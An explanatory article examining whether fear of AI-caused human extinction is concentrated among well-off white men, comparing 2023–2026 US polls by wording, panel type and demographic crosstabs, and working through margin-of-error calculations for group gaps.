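# Public opinion on AI extinction risk by gender, race and income

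## Who says that fear of AI extinction belongs to well-off white men, and how could polls test it?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the human race. In the most discussed scenario, engineers build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person at almost every mental task, and cannot control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters, most of them American, now ask the public about this risk, and some publish the answers by gender, race and income.

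Those breakdowns bear on an old complaint that fear of AI extinction belongs to well-off white men. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made it early, in a 2016 New York Times essay titled *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. The essay began with the warnings of Bostrom and Elon Musk, which had by then drawn millions of dollars and many conferences. She called the worry a distraction from the sexism and racism that programmers were already building into software used at work, at home and in the courts. She wrote that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men", and that for them, perhaps, the biggest threat was an "artificially intelligent apex predator", but for people who already face bias, "the threats are here".

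Seven years later Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said much the same in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), and she added an explanation. She said that "doomers" are of a particular race, gender and income level. In her view, they seldom suffer structural inequality because they are "wealthy enough to get out of it", or white enough, or male enough, so they think the biggest problem in the world is whether AI can set off a nuclear weapon. Her explanation yields a prediction that pollsters can test. If shelter from everyday injustice frees people to fear the apocalypse, that fear should rise with income and be higher among men than women and among white people than everyone else.

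The complaint resurfaced in September 2026, this time focused mainly on wealth. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk had all urged a slowdown in AI development, saying the technology might endanger humanity. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wondered why three multibillionaires would agree that their own products were so dangerous. Whatever they believed, she wrote, such talk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

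Crawford, Chowdhury and Lennard were all describing advocates: the loud voices, the doomers, the chief executives. None of the remarks quoted here is about what ordinary, well-paid white men think, or how their views compare with anyone else's. It is easy to move without noticing from "the people who warn about extinction are well-off white men" to "extinction is what well-off white men worry about". Polls can test the second claim.

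### Who works in AI safety

The people who work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from advanced AI, do somewhat fit the critics' description, and the evidence is best on gender. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and found that 84% were male. They also put the ratio of men to women at about nine to one, which fits the 84% only if about 7% of respondents were in neither category. They found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field, so the figures are only a rough guide to the field.

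The gender imbalance looks smaller in newer data. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers applicants to a research fellowship that is one of the ways into the field. Women made up 31% of the summer 2026 applicants in the data (430 women, 918 men and 25 non-binary people), up from 24% three cohorts earlier. About 8% of the men and 7% of the women met the mentors' standard, a difference well within chance. Applicants are not staff, and a field can stay mostly male for years after its intake changes. Still, a critic's description of the field based on how it looked in 2016, or even 2024, may be somewhat out of date.

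There is less evidence on race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, held to demand a halt to the AI race, as drawing between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white", but this is one reporter's impression of one crowd. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI group, told Rolling Stone India that she used to see four or five Black people at conferences of five to seven thousand, but those conferences covered AI in general, and most people there were not working on extinction. MATS collects applicants' race, but small groups and missing answers make the results hard to interpret.

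The claim that this fear belongs to the well-off rests mostly on famous examples. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer about conversations on extinction "among rich tech guys in San Francisco", a description most readers will connect with well-known figures. But a billionaire's signature on an open letter is weak evidence of what the typical safety researcher earns, and even weaker evidence of what the typical high earner fears.

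A poll of the public can't show who works in the field. MATS places around 120 fellows in a cohort, and a sample of a thousand American adults will rarely include anyone from a profession that small. The field's gender balance also doesn't show whether men and women in the general public differ in their worry about extinction. The field could be nine-tenths male even if women in general worried as much as men, or more.

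### What a pollster asks, and whom

A poll's headline figure, such as the share of all respondents who say they are worried, is called the topline. Because it combines everyone, it can't show whether well-off white men worry more than other people. That question, like nearly everything else in dispute here, depends on crosstabs, which are tables that split the same answers by group, such as men and women or bands of household income.

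It depends just as much on the question. Here, "extinction concern" means worry, as measured by a poll question, that AI could end the human race or threaten its survival. A poll could ask, "How concerned are you, if at all, that AI could cause the end of the human race?" "General AI concern" means unease about AI's effects on daily life or society, measured without mentioning extinction. A poll could ask, "Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited or more concerned?"

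People who answer "more concerned" to the question about daily life may be thinking of a job, a child's homework or a faked photograph rather than human extinction. Others may enjoy using AI every day and still think it could one day kill everyone. So if women are more uneasy than men about AI in general, that doesn't show whether they are more or less afraid of extinction. McCoy told Transformer that the anger some people feel over more immediate matters "doesn’t mean that they don’t believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He may be right, but pollsters have to ask about extinction directly to find out.

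Some poll questions measure both how worried people are about extinction and how high a priority they think it should be. For example, a pollster can ask whether people agree with the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A respondent who disagrees may think extinction impossible, or may think it possible but object to ranking it with nuclear war. Two groups could therefore give the same answer for different reasons.

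These surveys also differ in how they recruit respondents. Most run online and draw respondents from a standing pool called a panel. To build a probability panel, the pollster picks households at random, usually from a list of postal addresses, and invites the people who live there, so nearly every adult has some chance of being selected. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster then picks a sample of them that matches the adult population on traits such as age, gender, race and education.

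Opt-in samples are much cheaper, so pollsters can more easily ask unusual questions and ask them often. Their weakness is that matching corrects only for the traits the pollster matches on. If poor people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than poor people who don't, an opt-in sample could include the right number of poor people and still misrepresent their views. Its income crosstab would then understate the difference between how rich and poor people feel about AI. A probability panel reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because many of the people invited never reply.

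### Three claims inside one charge

The claim that fear of extinction is for well-off white men can mean at least three things, and a poll result that refutes one may not refute another.

The simplest version, the worry claim, is that well-off white men worry more about extinction than other people do. Polls can test this directly by asking about extinction and breaking down the answers by gender, race and income. Higher concern among men, white respondents and high earners would support the claim, while similar concern across groups, or higher concern among women, Black and Hispanic respondents and the poor, would count against it. There is some reason to expect results that count against it, since risk researchers have found that white men, on average, rate many hazards as less risky than other groups do.

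The charge concerns people who are white, male and well-off, but most published tables break results down by one trait at a time. For example, a country could have equal numbers of white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, with 50% worried in each of the first and last groups and 30% in each of the other two. Tables by gender and by race would each show 40% for both groups, even though worry among white men was 10 points above average. Opinion seldom divides this neatly, but separate tables for gender and race cannot rule it out, so a strict test of the worry claim needs a table that crosses them.

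Crawford and Chowdhury's statements are closer to a claim about ranking, since Crawford wrote of the *biggest* threat and Chowdhury of the *biggest* problems. Under this claim, many kinds of people may worry about extinction when asked, but only well-off white men put it ahead of AI's other harms, such as lost jobs, surveillance or biased software. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, gave critics an example. He told Rolling Stone India that machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, though he added that the latter were happening now and needed urgent attention.

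A question about extinction alone cannot test the priority claim, because a respondent can be "very concerned" about extinction and ten other things. The pollster has to make people choose, for instance by listing AI dangers and asking which one worries them most. The claim gains support if well-off white men pick extinction much more often than others do. It fails if all groups pick extinction at about the same rate, even a very low one. Fewer people will pick extinction from a longer list, but everyone in the poll sees the same list, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

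Lennard goes beyond ranking the harms and says that talk of extinction helps its speakers avoid addressing those already here. A poll could show whether people who fear extinction care less than others about surveillance or jobs, as one would expect if one worry crowded out the other, but it could not show what the executives intended.

The remaining possibility is that the worry began among well-off white men and spread from them to everyone else. This origin claim has become the most common one in the arguments of late 2026. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on a public it had "groomed for years", and that it exploited a myth of super-smart men ("it's always men"). Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, finds the same few circles both among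 the people building AI and among those sounding the alarm. These are rationalists, effective altruists (who use reasoning and evidence to work out how to do the most good) and longtermists (who give great weight to the far future). A scholarly paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describes how such a community grows by recruiting through web forums and career advice, producing forecasts and research papers, and running prize competitions. In 2022 the community received a large sum from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and its ideas soon reached newspapers and governments.

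Polls are a weak test of the claim that fear of AI extinction started with well-off white men. A good test would need the same extinction question asked every year, starting before the idea became widely known, with results broken down by gender, race and income each time. If concern rose first among well-off white men and only later among others, that would suggest the idea spread from them. If the groups were equally concerned in the earliest polls, that would count somewhat against the claim, although a critic could answer that the idea had already spread by then. A single recent poll is nearly useless here. Equal worry across groups would be the strongest evidence against the separate claim that mainly well-off white men worry about extinction, but it is also what we would see if the idea had started with a few rich men in California and then reached everybody.

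The fear could also have more than one source. Ball himself says that the industry drew on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, and people who grew up on those stories may have feared such machines well before any executive warned them. Pollsters could ask worried respondents where they first encountered the idea. The answers would depend on memory, but they would be more direct evidence of the fear's origin than any comparison of men with women or rich with poor.

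## How many people worry that AI could end humanity, and how much depends on the wording?

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who were concerned that AI could end humanity, or thought it likely, ranged from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. In the spring, YouGov (2026), which polls a large online panel, found that 45% of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Two months later, The Argument, a political magazine, found that 27% of registered voters thought AI extinction likely. At the end of September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. Opinion probably shifted a little over those months, but most of the spread comes from differences in the questions.

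### The question YouGov has repeated since 2023

Changes in opinion are easiest to see by following one question over time. YouGov asks people to say how concerned they are that AI could bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". The possible answers are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, and not sure. YouGov (2023) first asked this of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, so 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

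Concern then fell gradually. It was 43% when YouGov asked 1,989 adults in November 2023, and 36% a year later in a survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs reported in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* It rose again in 2025, when YouGov (2025) found 37% concerned in March and 43% in June. By April 2026 it was 45%, almost exactly where it had been three years earlier.

Some of these changes are too small to trust. A sample of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so the rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance, and the six-point rise in the spring of 2025 is only just large enough to take seriously. The fall from 46% to 36% is more reliable because it is bigger and the first sample was so large. In April 2023, November 2023, June 2025 and April 2026, fewer than one person in five was *very* concerned, and most of the people in the headline figure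 chose "somewhat".

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Concern among conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. If concern among moderates did not fall over the same period, concern in the country as a whole rose too, though by far less than the 19-point rise among liberals.

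### The main polls side by side

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A researcher had just quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and executives' calls for a slowdown were in the news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Both reports say about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, which is slightly high, since the three shares add up to 63%.

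The same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. That result doesn't measure concern about extinction, because AI could harm many people without coming close to killing everyone.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, polled 2,444 American adults to replicate and extend YouGov's first poll. YouGov had already run a second version that month. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. In early 2026, YouGov replaced "AI" with "a technology" in its usual question.

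In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's own words and everything else is paraphrase.

| Date | Pollster | Sample | Question | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults, opt-in panel | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens, opt-in panel | The same, alongside eight other causes and after a screening question | 46% concerned |
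| 14 April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults, online | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years and within 50 | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 adults, opt-in panel | As on 3 April 2023 | 43% concerned |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | YouGov, via MarketingProfs | 1,110 adults, opt-in panel | As on 3 April 2023 | 36% concerned |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Opt-in panel | As on 3 April 2023 | 37% concerned |
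| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov | 1,112 adult citizens, opt-in panel | As on 3 April 2023 | 43% concerned |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | US adults, opt-in panel | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov | 2,177 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in panel | As on 3 April 2023 | 45% concerned |
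| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of AI extinction | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico, via The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults, online | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
| 30 September 2026 (release) | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

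More than half of these rows come from YouGov's opt-in panel. This makes YouGov's figures easy to compare with one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If people who join the panel are unusually nervous or unusually relaxed about AI, all of those figures are biased in the same direction.

### YouGov's second attempt in April 2023

The 2023 polls are too old to show what people think now, but one of them is still the most useful test of whether the wording created the worry. In YouGov's first poll, the extinction question came third. Respondents had just been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether they would support a pause in some AI development. The pause question mentioned an open letter in which technology leaders cited "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics of the poll could reasonably suspect that these earlier questions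 had made people more worried. The extinction question also seemed to assume that AI could end the human race.

So a few days later YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens again, with different questions leading up to it. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause later in the survey. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned people were about it. It then asked how likely AI was to end the human race, as one of nine possible causes. People who answered "impossible" skipped the question about concern.

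Eighteen percent of respondents were very concerned and 28% were somewhat concerned, again totaling 46%. One in ten called extinction by AI impossible. Another survey firm, Conjointly, got similar results from the same question.

That is reassuring, though YouGov changed several things at once, and some of the changes may have cancelled others out. Removing the talk of profound risks should have lowered concern about AI, but opening with the end of the human race could well have raised it. Support for a six-month pause fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second among people who saw identical wording, and opposition rose from 13% to 19%. YouGov randomly assigned other respondents to a version with no arguments, where support was 57%, or one with arguments from both sides, where it was 60%. The order of the questions, the slightly different population or the passing of a week seems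 to have mattered more than the phrasing.

AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction, with 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66%, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. Fewer people were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) or an alien invasion (25%). Since a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about aliens, people evidently don't need to be very worried to choose "somewhat concerned". But they didn't choose it for every threat. Only 10% were concerned about all nine, and 17% were concerned about none.

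Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. Before the list appeared, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. A few minutes later, 66% of the same sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. But that fallacy is about probability, and it isn't illogical to worry more about a specific threat than an abstract one. Polls about AI extinction also name a specific cause, which may raise the concern they record.

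The "technology" poll of early 2026 may show the same thing on a smaller scale. YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and, about a month later, 45% concerned that AI would. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because AI is a technology. A four-point gap could be chance with these samples, so the 2023 comparison is much better evidence.

### Likely, and likely by when

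Asking about likelihood instead of concern made little difference in YouGov's second 2023 poll. 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about that possibility.

Setting a deadline changed the answers. Asked about the end of humanity from any cause, 51% of the same respondents thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten. For AI specifically, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Both figures are far below YouGov's 44%, although Rethink Priorities polled only three days after YouGov finished. Someone who says that AI will probably end humanity "eventually" may be thinking of the year 2500, and can say so without being worried.

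The answer scale also accounts for some of that difference. On a separate question about whether AI will become more intelligent than people, Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% thought it at least moderately likely and 15% not at all likely. The remaining 18% seem to have chosen an option between the two. On the extinction question, Rethink Priorities would count someone who chose that option as a no, but the same person might well have told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely".

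The level of worry reported from Politico's poll depends on which answers are counted. In the poll, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 37% saw at least a significant risk, and 63% saw at least a moderate one. Headline writers used the 63% figure. It's also hard to know what the 17% meant, because a respondent might be almost certain that AI has the power to destroy humanity but much less certain that it will.

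The two recent likelihood polls without a short deadline differ by more than any of this would suggest. Yahoo and YouGov got 53% in October 2025, and The Argument got 27% the following June. The Argument polled registered voters, but they are unlikely to be so much less worried than everyone else. The difference in outcomes may matter more, since "destroy humanity" can suggest a ruined civilisation with survivors, while extinction leaves nobody. A fall of 26 points in eight months would be extraordinary, and YouGov found no such fall in concern when it repeated its own question. Concern was 43% before the October poll and 45% between the two polls.

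In September 2026 YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. "Realistic" is a lower bar than "likely", since a person who puts the odds at one in fifty could fairly call the prospect realistic but would have to answer "unlikely" to the Yahoo question.

### Choosing from a list, and answering unprompted

The share of people who cite AI as an extinction threat falls furthest when they have to rank it against other dangers or name threats unprompted. Rethink Priorities asked American respondents which threat was most likely to cause human extinction, and only 4% picked AI, fewer than picked any of the other four specific threats listed.

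This is consistent with YouGov's 46%, since people can be concerned about AI and still put nuclear war first. Letting them choose more than one threat helps, but they can still leave AI out if they think other threats are more likely. When YouGov asked in August 2025 for up to three likely causes of extinction, nuclear war came first at 55%.

When Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name threats to humanity unprompted, without offering a list, 9% mentioned AI. This doesn't show that Britons are twice as worried as Americans, despite the American figure of 4%, because people can name more than one threat in an open answer and the countries may differ anyway. It is more useful to compare the unprompted figures with the prompted ones. Far more people agree that AI might end the human race than bring it up themselves, so most of them recognise the worry when a pollster describes it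 but seldom have it in mind beforehand.

The pollsters were measuring different things, so none of these figures is the true number. Critics can use a real poll result to argue that hardly anyone cares about extinction (4%), and campaigners can use one to argue that nearly everyone does (73%).

### What "concerned" measures

YouGov's question is also ambiguous, as a commenter pointed out in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion of the first poll. People asked "how concerned are you" may say how worried they are, taking into account how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think extinction would be. Someone who gives AI a one in ten thousand chance of ending the human race might answer "not very concerned" on the first reading and "very concerned" on the second.

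The second 2023 poll gives good reason to think that most people consider how likely extinction is, not only how bad it would be. If they didn't, the figures would be close to worthless. All nine causes on YouGov's list lead to the end of the human race, so people rating only the badness of that outcome should have been about equally concerned by each. Instead, concern ranged from 66% for nuclear weapons to 25% for aliens.

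People's concern about extinction doesn't depend only on how likely they think it is. While 62% of respondents thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were concerned about one, so some people thought it likely but weren't concerned. Perhaps believers see no use in worrying about God's plans, or even look forward to them. For AI, the shares who thought extinction likely and who were concerned about it were nearly equal, but they weren't necessarily the same people.

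"Concerned" may also be a weaker word than "worried". In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. This measured worry about AI in general, with no mention of extinction. So about 28% were at least fairly worried about AI, while 46% in the same month were concerned that it would end the human race. Since extinction would itself be a negative effect of AI, many of those who said they were concerned were probably agreeing that extinction is a serious matter, without feeling much worry in daily life.

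This matters when comparing groups, because two groups could both be 45% concerned even if one thinks extinction is more likely and the other worries more about any given risk. A likelihood question is better for measuring what people expect, but the concern question is better suited to testing the critics' charge. Crawford and Chowdhury were writing about who is afraid, and fear depends on both how likely something seems and how terrible it would be.

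### Soft wording, and who paid

Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest figure of 2026, and it comes from the question with the softest wording. The poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That includes threats humanity would survive, and "could potentially" covers almost any possibility. Respondents could also have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

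Quinnipiac's lack of a "not sure" option also matters. In April 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's are unaccounted for. Quinnipiac also reports that some people "volunteer" answers to another question, which suggests that an interviewer reads out the choices, and people rarely tell an interviewer they don't know unless that option is offered. Excluding the undecided from both polls puts concern at 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, which narrows the 28-point gap by about eight points. The wording and September's alarming news must account for the rest, and no poll separates their effects.

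The same effect appeared in an earlier poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that presses for regulation of AI. In 2023 it found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race, compared with YouGov's 46% from the same year. Softer wording seems able to produce a figure that high even without a campaigning sponsor. Quinnipiac, a university that doesn't campaign on the issue, used similar words three years later and got 73%.

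None of the polls in the table comes from a group set up to campaign on AI. News outlets, a university and YouGov published most of them. Rethink Priorities, a research body, has ties to one of the communities that critics blame for spreading the fear that AI could end humanity, but its polls produced the lowest figures.

The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults surveyed in autumn 2025 supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. In Politico's poll a year later, at the height of the alarm, 48% supported a pause when the alternative was to carry on for the sake of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, including slowing down, only 30% wanted development to stop until someone could evaluate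 the safety of powerful systems. The institute could have got its higher figure without manipulating the survey, because it is hard to oppose waiting until something dangerous is safe, and support for waiting drops once people can choose something milder.

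## How large must a gap between groups be before it means anything?

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 adult American citizens taken on 14–16 August 2025, 16% of men and 17% of women picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction, a gap too small to mean much. The gap by income was larger, with 15% of people with family incomes under $50,000 picking AI, against 21% of people on $100,000 or more. Those six points are still too few to support the critics' charge, although this is the pattern we would expect if the critics were right.

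The question offered eleven possible causes and let people select up to three. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth, at 16% overall. The question is a good example to work through because YouGov published everything needed for the calculation and asked it again six weeks later, though it doesn't quite measure concern about extinction.

### The margin of error of a gap

YouGov gave this poll a margin of error of 3.8 points either way. It is tempting to hold the six-point income gap against that figure and call the gap real. But the published margin is for one percentage from the whole sample, while a gap involves two percentages, each from only part of the sample and each with an error of its own. For two separate groups the margin is

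margin of the gap = 1.96 × √( D × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that gave the answer, written as decimals, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed in each group, and D is the design effect. Each fraction is a variance, a measure of how much that group's percentage would vary if the pollster kept drawing new samples. The variances add because the groups contain different people, so chance error in the sample of men doesn't affect the sample of women. The 1.96 turns the result into a 95% range.

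A different rule applies to election polls. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that the margin of error for a candidate's lead is about twice the margin for a single candidate's share. Both shares come from the same voters, so a poll that overstates one candidate's share usually understates the other's. For a gap between two separate groups of equal size, the margin is about 1.4 times the margin for either group.

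The design effect comes from weighting. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in the sample, which makes the results less precise than the sample size suggests. In the August poll the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent's answers counted almost a hundred times as much as another's. CBS News (2026), which also uses YouGov's panel, publishes the usual approximation with its results. It divides the standard deviation of the weights by their mean, squares the result and adds 1. YouGov sets the mean at one and reports a standard deviation of 0.851, so D = 1 + 0.851² = 1.72. The 1,128 respondents therefore give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 654 people.

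That design effect is ordinary. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability panel, had a design effect of 1.68. But many published polls leave the design effect out and so understate their margins of error, according to the polling firm Langer Research Associates.

### The August poll, worked through

YouGov interviewed 488 men and 640 women, so a gap between them on this question has to reach about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The actual gap was one point. The variance is 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 488 = 0.000275 for men and 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 640 = 0.000220 for women. The unrounded variances add up to 0.000496, which the design effect raises to 0.000855. The square root of that is the standard error, 0.0292, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.057, or 5.7 points.

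The margin is wider for race because YouGov interviewed 721 white respondents but 145 Black and 178 Hispanic ones. Most of the error comes from the smaller group, so interviewing thousands more white people would barely reduce it. For income, the bottom band had 450 people and the top band 242. The table gives the results, along with those from YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), which asked 1,101 adult citizens about the same list on 25–27 September.

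| Groups compared | Chose AI, August | Gap needed, August | Chose AI, September | Chose AI, both polls pooled | Gap needed, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 17% / 16% | 5.7 points | 12% / 12% | 15% / 14% | 3.9 points |
| Black / white | 17% / 16% | 8.8 points | 9% / 13% | 13% / 14% | 5.8 points |
| Hispanic / white | 20% / 16% | 8.5 points | 9% / 13% | 15% / 14% | 5.5 points |
| $100,000 or more / under $50,000 | 21% / 15% | 8.0 points | 9% / 12% | 15% / 14% | 5.1 points |

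None of the August gaps is large enough to mean anything. The income gap comes closest. Without the design effect, its margin of error would be only 6.1 points, almost exactly the size of the gap.

These margins are approximate. YouGov rounds its percentages, so a published gap of one point could be anywhere from zero to two points. The calculation also applies the whole sample's design effect to every group, although Kalton, Brick and Lê warn in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that the design effect varies between estimates from the same survey. The resulting error is probably small. If the design effect among Black respondents were 2 instead of 1.72, the gap needed between Black and white respondents would rise only from 8.8 points to 9.3. As a check, the same method gives a margin of 3.8 points for the whole sample, which matches the margin YouGov published.

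The formula also assumes random sampling, which an opt-in panel doesn't provide, so the calculated margin is best read as a minimum.

The August figures also don't show that the groups agree. They are compatible with Black Americans being eight points less likely than white Americans to pick AI, or ten points more likely, and either would be a big difference when the average is 16%. If the true gap were exactly as large as the margin, a poll of this size would miss it about half the time.

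Gaps on questions about concern must be even larger to mean anything, because sampling error is greatest for answers that about half of people give. About 45% of Americans tell YouGov they are concerned that AI will end the human race. If the groups were the same size as in August, a gap on that question would have to reach about 8 points between men and women, 10 between the top and bottom income groups, and 12 between Black and white respondents.

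### More people, and more comparisons

A poll's margin of error shrinks with the square root of its sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Pooling two polls of similar size cuts it by about 30%. The pooled figures in the table weight YouGov's rounded percentages by the number of people interviewed, and they show very little of August's pattern. In August the top income band was six points more likely than the bottom band to choose AI, but in September it was three points less likely. The order of the Hispanic and white figures also reversed. In the pooled figures, every gap is less than two points.

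Pooling the polls assumes that they measured the same thing. In September, YouGov asked about God, the Rapture and the Book of Revelation before the list, and the overall share choosing AI fell from 16% to 12%, a drop near the limit of what chance could explain. The groups can still be compared if the earlier questions affected them all about equally.

YouGov's first poll on AI extinction, in April 2023, had 20,810 respondents. With the same mix of groups and the same design effect, a sample that size has margins of error about 4.3 times smaller than the August poll's. If 45% of respondents are concerned, a gap of about 2 points between men and women would exceed the margin of error, as would a gap of about 3 points between Black and white respondents. The 2023 poll's split by race is therefore far more precise than any split in a poll of a thousand people, although a large sample doesn't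 correct for a biased panel.

Small polls also produce convincing gaps by chance. At the 95% standard, one comparison in twenty will exceed its margin even when the groups hold identical views. The AI row of the August table allows seven comparisons by gender, race and income, so the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 30%. Comparing groups by age, party, vote and region as well, across all thirteen possible answers, gives about 300 comparisons, about 15 of which would exceed their margins by chance alone.

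The AI row probably contains an example of this. The largest gap is between regions, with 25% of people in the Northeast choosing AI and 11% in the West. That 14-point gap is well beyond the margin of error of about 9 points, but in September the gap was only 1 point, with 14% in the Northeast and 13% in the West.

By contrast, men were more likely than women to choose a meteor or asteroid in both polls, by 27% to 17% in August and 30% to 21% in September. Both gaps exceed their margins of error and are almost the same size, so polls of this size can detect a real gender gap of about ten points. A repeated gap is much better evidence than a single large one. A comparison that someone had a reason to make beforehand also deserves more trust than one found by searching the results. Comparisons by gender, race and income meet that standard here because the critics named these groups years before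 the polls.

### People who click without reading

Opt-in panels include some "bogus respondents", people who join for the rewards and click through surveys without trying to answer truthfully. They aren't spread evenly through a sample, so they can distort comparisons between groups.

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes asking opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic and 2% of everyone else. The true share rounds to zero. In a separate opt-in poll from December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew used the same wording with its own probability panel, 3% of that age group agreed. YouGov ran the December poll with The Economist, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In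 Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Most polls on AI extinction also draw on YouGov's panel.

Careless clicking inflates rare views most. If 3% of people hold a view, and a tenth of the sample clicks carelessly and says yes half the time, the poll will show about 8%. If 45% hold the view, the same clicking barely changes the figure. This makes careless clicking less of a problem for questions about extinction concern, but it can still create false gaps between groups. If 45% of both white and Hispanic adults are concerned, but 5% of white respondents and 20% of Hispanic respondents click carelessly and choose "concerned" four-fifths of the time, the poll will show 47% of white and 52% of Hispanic respondents concerned. A larger sample would make this false gap look more certain.

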